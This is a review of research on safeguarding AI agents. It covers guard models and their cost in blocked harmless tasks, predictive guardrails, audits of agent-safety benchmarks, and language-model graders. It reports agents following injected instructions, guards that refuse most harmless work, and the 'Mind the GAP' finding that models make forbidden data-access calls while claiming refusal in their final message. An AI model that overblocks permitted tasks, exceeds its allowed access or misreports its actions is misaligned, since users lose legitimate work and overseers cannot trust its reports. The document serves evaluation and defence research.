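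Mou and colleagues compared the two guards on TS-Bench. On the AgentDojo examples, AGrail with GPT-4o had an F1 score of 58.1, barely above GPT-4o alone (56.6) and far below TS-Guard (86.2). AGrail took 8.75 seconds per check, and TS-Guard took 1.36. The comparison may favor TS-Guard because the same team built it and TS-Bench, but AGrail's delay would still be a problem for any agent that makes many calls.

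### How much useful work do guards cost?

*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from one of the laboratories behind ToolSafe, gives a better idea of the downside. It tests several guards, including its own, on the same newer agent, Qwen3.6 35B. The table shows the results on AgentHarm, which has both harmful and harmless tasks. ShieldAgent is the small judge model from *Agent-SafetyBench*, and Qwen3 4B is a general model not specially trained as a guard.

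| Guard | Score on harmful tasks (lower is safer) | Harmless tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 14.0 | 67.3 |
| TS-Guard | 5.4 | 58.4 |
| StepGuard | 3.4 | 52.8 |
| ShieldAgent | 1.3 | 18.7 |

Each guard in the table that improved safety also reduced the share of harmless tasks the agent finished. TS-Guard lowered that share by 12.5 percentage points, and with ShieldAgent the agent finished very few harmless tasks.

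The trade-off was much milder for prompt injection. On AgentDojo, TS-Guard cut attack success from 25.1% to 6.2%, while task completion rose from 89.7% to 92.8%. This is probably because the attacker's instruction is separate from the user's task, so an agent can ignore the instruction and still complete the task. When the user may be the source of the harm, the guard has to classify the task itself as acceptable or not, and wrongly rejecting it means that none of the task gets done.

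Training also affects how well a guard balances blocking attacks with letting the agent complete its tasks. StepGuard's training gives more weight to whichever class, safe or unsafe, the model currently gets wrong more often. This weighting raised task completion on AgentDojo from 85.3% to 90.7% compared with the same reinforcement learning without it, while attack success rose only from 0.9% to 1.2%.

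Zheng and colleagues also hand-labelled 100 records from an NVIDIA dataset, half of them unsafe, and tested the guards on them. TS-Guard classified 56% correctly, little better than guessing, while StepGuard classified 82% correctly. The comparison is somewhat unfair to TS-Guard, which learned to judge single calls, whereas StepGuard also trained on whole records. Still, the result suggests that TS-Guard's high scores on TS-Bench don't carry over to every kind of agent record. Defences tested only against fixed attacks can also look stronger than they are.

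### Guards that predict consequences

Some agent actions look harmless at first but cause trouble several steps later. A *predictive guard* is meant to catch these by having a model forecast what an action will lead to. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the forecasts help.

They ran four agents in three settings: with no forecasts, with forecasts that the agent could request and was free to ignore, and with mandatory checks, in which the guard could block an action and make the agent revise it. By default, each agent's underlying model also made the forecasts. One test used digital workflows and the other used simulated household tasks. The table compares no forecasts with mandatory checks.

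| Agent | Safety score, digital | Task completion score, digital | Household tasks completed safely (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0 → 22.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4 → 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3 → 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5 → 26.0 |

Mandatory checks made all four agents safer on the digital tasks, though three of them completed less work. On the household tasks, only Gemini 3.7 Flash clearly benefited. Optional forecasts helped little, and they lowered the safety scores of Qwen3.5 27B and GLM-5.3 Flash on the digital tasks. Mandatory checks also used 6.31 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) on the digital tasks and 3.15 times as many on the household ones.

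One problem was the quality of the forecasts. In a separate test on recorded runs, several models missed many more risks when they had to predict beyond the next action. Their overall accuracy didn't reflect this because most actions were safe, so a model could score well by predicting no risk.

The agents also did not always use the forecasts as intended. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the content of Qwen3.5 27B's forecasts with irrelevant text, its safety score on the digital tasks rose by another 3.5 points, but its completion score fell by 10.5. When they inverted the forecasts, safety reached 90.1 and completion fell to 13.7. Much of the apparent safety gain can therefore come from obstructing the agent, whether or not the guard has correctly identified the danger.

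These results don't directly contradict ToolSafe, whose guard checks the current call rather than forecasting later events. But they show why a safety score on its own is weak evidence that a guard works. Even accurate information about the next step did not improve Qwen3.5 27B's scores. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the forecasts with the results of running each action in an isolated copy of the environment, the model scored 84.7 for safety, about the same as with ordinary forecasts, and 78.3 for completion, which was lower.

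## Do the benchmark scores measure the risk an agent poses?

In July 2026, Wang and colleagues audited four benchmarks to see whether comparing models on a single safety score is a sound way to choose one for an agent. They reran R-Judge, InjecAgent, AgentHarm and AgentDojo with the official code on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. They found that one benchmark's score could not substitute for another's, and they also found a weakness in R-Judge's main score.

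### What F1 hides

R-Judge ranks models by F1. Suppose that a share p of the records is unsafe and a model answers "unsafe" every time. It catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. A share p of its labels is correct, so its precision is p. This gives

F1 = 2p/(1 + p)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so answering "unsafe" every time scores 69.0 out of 100. Five of the 21 models with usable output scored lower, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. The constant answer scores higher when a larger share of the records is unsafe.

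Unlike F1, *balanced accuracy*, the average of recall and specificity, gives direct credit for safe records that a model labels correctly. A model that gives every record the same label scores 50 on it. The table shows both measures for GPT-4o, using results from the original R-Judge paper, and for two models from the audit. The recall figures for those two models, and Llama's F1, are calculated from the audit's other numbers.

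| Model | Recall | Specificity | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unsafe" | 100 | 0 | 69.0 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 85.0 | 51.7 | 74.4 | 68.3 |
| o3-mini | about 55 | 97 | 70.2 | 76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 100 | 4 | about 70 | 52 |

GPT-4o's F1 is only about five points above the constant answer's, but its balanced accuracy is 18 points higher. The models in the last two rows have about the same F1, but a developer choosing a guard model would see them as very different, because o3-mini almost never raised a false alarm and missed nearly half of the unsafe records, while Llama 3.1 8B labelled almost everything unsafe.

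Yuan and colleagues report recall and specificity alongside F1 for R-Judge, so readers can calculate balanced accuracy. They can't do so when a leaderboard or later paper quotes only F1. This omission matters less for the best models. With R-Judge's mix of records, an F1 of 97.4, which Gemini 3.1 Pro has since reached, requires a specificity of at least 94%. An F1 of 82.0, like that of Qwen3.5 4B, guarantees a specificity of only about 51%.

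The choice of measure also changes what R-Judge seems to test. Wang and colleagues compared 20 models' R-Judge results with the models' scores on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.76 for F1 and 0.71 for balanced accuracy but only 0.16 for specificity. More knowledgeable models tended to be better judges overall, but knowledge was only weakly related to how often a model raised false alarms.

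### Different tests, different rankings

Eighteen models had usable scores on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, and the three benchmarks ranked them differently. The table shows some of these models. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer. The InjecAgent score is one minus the attack success rate among valid outputs, and the AgentHarm score is one minus the average share of each harmful task that the agent carried out.

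| Model | R-Judge, balanced accuracy | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Large | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama 3.1 8B was the safest of the 18 models on AgentHarm and one of the least safe on InjecAgent. GPT-4.1 nano was the safest on InjecAgent but scored less than half as much as Llama on AgentHarm. Chance in the selection of test cases is unlikely to explain such differences, because when Wang and colleagues randomly split each benchmark in half, the models ranked in nearly the same order on both halves.

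Helping a malicious user and obeying an outsider's hidden instruction are different failures, so benchmarks that test them can disagree without any of them being wrong. Neither score measures an agent's safety in general.

The audit also shows that comparing only a few models can easily mislead. Among the first seven models, specificity on R-Judge and safety on AgentHarm had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested that models that raised fewer false alarms were more likely to do harm. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. About a quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Many papers in this field test only a handful of models, so similar patterns in their results may also be due to chance.

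Wang and colleagues tested whether the scores predict behavior outside the benchmarks. After adjusting for general knowledge, they compared the scores with results from three other tests: ordinary customer service tasks, fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or leak information, and harmful requests with jailbreaks. The only clear link was a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test across 19 models. Both measure willingness to help with harm, so the correlation supports reading AgentHarm as a measure of that willingness and nothing broader. None of the three benchmarks clearly predicted blackmail or leaking.

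With 18 models, the audit could reliably detect only strong correlations, of about 0.62 or more, so it may have missed weaker ones. It ran each model once per benchmark, and only five models completed AgentDojo. None of the outside tests measures harm from agents in real use.

A second study, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, catalogues 40 benchmarks of agent behaviour from 2023 to early 2026. It lists R-Judge separately, as a judging test. Twenty-four of the 40 measure only safety, so an agent that refused every request could score well on them. Only five run agents in live systems or in isolated copies of real software. None is mainly meant to test whether an agent stays safe when someone rewords a request.

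The study also ran 12 newer models on AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break ethical or legal rules to meet performance targets. The four rankings agreed no better than chance, with a Kendall's W of 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). Grok 4.20, for example, was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo.

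This evidence is weaker than it looks. Ten of the 12 models resisted all 50 InjecAgent attacks in the study, so that benchmark barely ranked them. Surprisingly, the paper also reports that AgentDojo attacks succeeded every time against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which had resisted every InjecAgent attack. The paper attributes this to highly capable agents following every instruction, including injected ones. But Zheng and colleagues found that only 25.1% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded against an unguarded Qwen3.6 35B, so someone should repeat the AgentDojo runs before anyone relies on them. The InjecAgent results do suggest that its 2024 attacks are now too easy for most leading models.

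### Does recognising danger mean avoiding it?

Tests of whether a model can recognise danger matter more if a model that recognises danger also avoids it. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this by presenting the same situations to nine models in three ways. They started with 328 simulated runs in which an agent had done something risky, such as deleting files from a nearly full disk without checking whether they were important.

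In the knowledge test, the model read a short description of the situation and said whether the action was risky. In the identification test, it read the interaction record instead. In the execution test, it took over the run just before the risky action and chose what to do next.

| Test | Average pass rate (%) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 99.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
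| Identification | 78.2 | 88.4 | 81.1 |
| Execution | 13.3 | 18.3 | 9.1 |

The gap between identifying risks and acting safely was no smaller for more capable models. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, identified 88.4% of the risks but acted safely in only 15.6% of cases.

But the design probably exaggerates the gap. The first two tests contain only risky cases, so a model that always answered "yes" would pass both. The third starts from situations where agents had already acted unsafely, so 13.3% is not an estimate of how often agents act safely in general.

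The models also did much better when the prompt included safety guidelines. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate on the execution test rose from 18.3% to 55.2%, and DeepSeek-R1's rose to 69.2%. Llama 3.1 70B's rose only from 4.9% to 16.5%. Most of these models could therefore apply more of their knowledge than they did by default, but a large gap remained between their knowledge and their actions.

The audit supports this conclusion. Across models, specificity on R-Judge had a correlation of 0.30 with resistance to the attacks in InjecAgent, and almost none with safety on AgentHarm. A high score on a judging test is better evidence that a model would make a good guard than that it would be a safe agent. When Tang and colleagues had a second copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet review the agent's proposed actions, the pass rate rose to 79.6%.

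A model's words and actions can also differ within a single run. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models simulated tools from regulated fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals, then asked for data the models were not supposed to access. Their GAP benchmark counts the runs in which a model makes a forbidden tool call but refuses the request in its final message.

Even when the prompt told the models to check that each action was authorised, they refused but still made a forbidden call 219 times, in about 5% of runs with that prompt. When the prompt encouraged tool use instead, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs but made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 7% of its refusals. A test that checked only the final message would have counted all of these runs as safe.

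In some of these cases, the model may have refused because of what the tool call returned. Cartagena and Teixeira score refusal only on the final message, so a model that opens a patient's file and then declines to share it counts as a GAP case. They point out that 167 of the 219 cases involved a single forbidden call, which they consider hard to explain as exploration. But a single call followed by a refusal is also what we would expect if the model refused in response to the data. The model has still accessed data it should not have, though that is less serious than passing the data on.

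### Should a failed attempt count as safe?

An agent can avoid doing harm because it refuses or because it isn't capable enough. AgentHarm's main score doesn't separate the two, because it measures how much of the harmful task the agent completes. An agent that tries to commit fraud and fails therefore looks safer than one that succeeds. This may help explain why Llama 3.1 8B came first on AgentHarm, since fewer than 40% of its outputs on InjecAgent were valid.

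Refusals explain part of the safety score. Wang and colleagues had another model count the refusals in the AgentHarm runs, and the refusal rate had a correlation of 0.69 with the score. With a correlation of that size, incompetence could still have a large effect on the ranking.

Counting failures as safe makes sense for measuring how much harm an agent could do today, but it is a poor guide to what will happen when the developer switches to a more capable model or gives the agent better tools. WASP, a test of prompt injection on websites, reports that agents started to follow the attacker's instructions in up to 86% of cases but often failed to finish the job, which it calls "security by incompetence". Reporting refusals, attempts and completed harm separately would serve both purposes.

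An agent can also look safe by not using its tools. In the GAP study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs with a neutral prompt, compared with 21–33% for the other five models. But it made no tool calls at all in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11–24% of the time. DeepSeek V3.2 appeared safer when the prompt encouraged it to use tools. It avoided forbidden calls in 50% of runs, up from 21%, mostly because it more often made no calls at all.

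InjecAgent leaves out invalid outputs to avoid rewarding weak agents, but this is not neutral either. Wang and colleagues found that less knowledgeable models tended to produce more invalid outputs, so the rule excludes more of the evidence for exactly those models. It can also change the ranking:

| Model | Attacks resisted, valid outputs only (%) | If invalid outputs count as successful attacks (%) | If invalid outputs count as safe (%) |
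|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 77.8 | 59.7 | 83.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.0 | 70.3 | 71.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 94.0 | 77.7 | 95.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.9 | 12.3 | 73.7 |

Mixtral 8x22B scores higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash under two of the three rules and lower under the third. GPT-4.1 nano scores higher than Llama 3.1 8B under all three, because its lowest possible score is above Llama's highest. The audit publishes the full range of each model's possible scores, so readers can see which comparisons depend on the rule.

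### Can a language model grade the results?

People are too slow and expensive to grade every run. Of the 40 benchmarks in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, 28 use fixed rules, such as checking whether the agent called the attacker's tool. Seven use a language model as the grader, and the rest use a mix of methods or human-written criteria. Rules are consistent but can miss harm that their designers did not foresee. Language models can take context into account, but according to the study they tend to give higher scores to longer answers and their own output, and their verdicts can depend on the order of the options.

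The best evidence in this literature for using language models as graders comes from R-Judge, where GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.91 with human ratings. The correlation was 0.89 when GPT-4 rated its own analyses, so there was little sign of bias towards its own output. But the check covered only 50 unsafe records, and GPT-4 was given the annotators' description of the risk as an answer key. Its ratings could also be consistently too high and still correlate strongly with human ones.

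Grading without an answer key is harder. *AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai et al., 2025) introduced ASSEBench, a set of 2,293 labelled interaction records for testing graders. (This team is different from the one behind AGrail, despite the shared surnames.) On the 817 records about attacks, GPT-4o had an F1 of only 51.0 and an accuracy of 60.2%.

Their method, AgentAuditor, gives the grading model worked examples to follow. The model first tags each record with its setting, type of risk and the agent's behaviour. AgentAuditor then picks out a small set of representative records, and the model writes an explanation of the correct label for each. When grading a new record, the model receives the three most similar examples with their explanations. This raised GPT-4o's F1 on the attack records to 85.5. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking reached 93.2% accuracy, close to the 94.3% average for a single human annotator.

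This shows that language models can grade well when they have good examples. But the examples came from the same dataset as the test records and carried the correct labels, so we can't conclude that the models would grade an unfamiliar kind of agent well. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that errors in those labels make the method less effective.

Graders sometimes disagree because they apply different standards, not because one has made a mistake. Luo and colleagues labelled the ambiguous records in their safety set twice, once strictly and once leniently. Without AgentAuditor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 87.3 against the strict labels and 74.9 against the lenient ones, while GPT-4.1 scored 78.8 and 86.9. Which is the better grader depends on how cautious the developer wants the agent to be.

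Language model graders seem more dependable when the question is narrow. In the audit, replacing the grader barely changed how the models ranked on the jailbreak test or the blackmail and leaking scenarios. The correlations between the original and replacement graders were 0.98 and 0.97. In the GAP study, GPT-5.2 and a simple pattern-matching rule agreed 97.1% of the time on whether the text was safe.

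The execution test by Tang and colleagues uses the grader from ToolEmu to assess a broader criterion, whether an action was completely safe. That grader's ratings agreed only moderately with those of human annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.478, according to Cartagena and Teixeira), so the 13.3% pass rate is less certain than the finding that models often take risks they can recognise.
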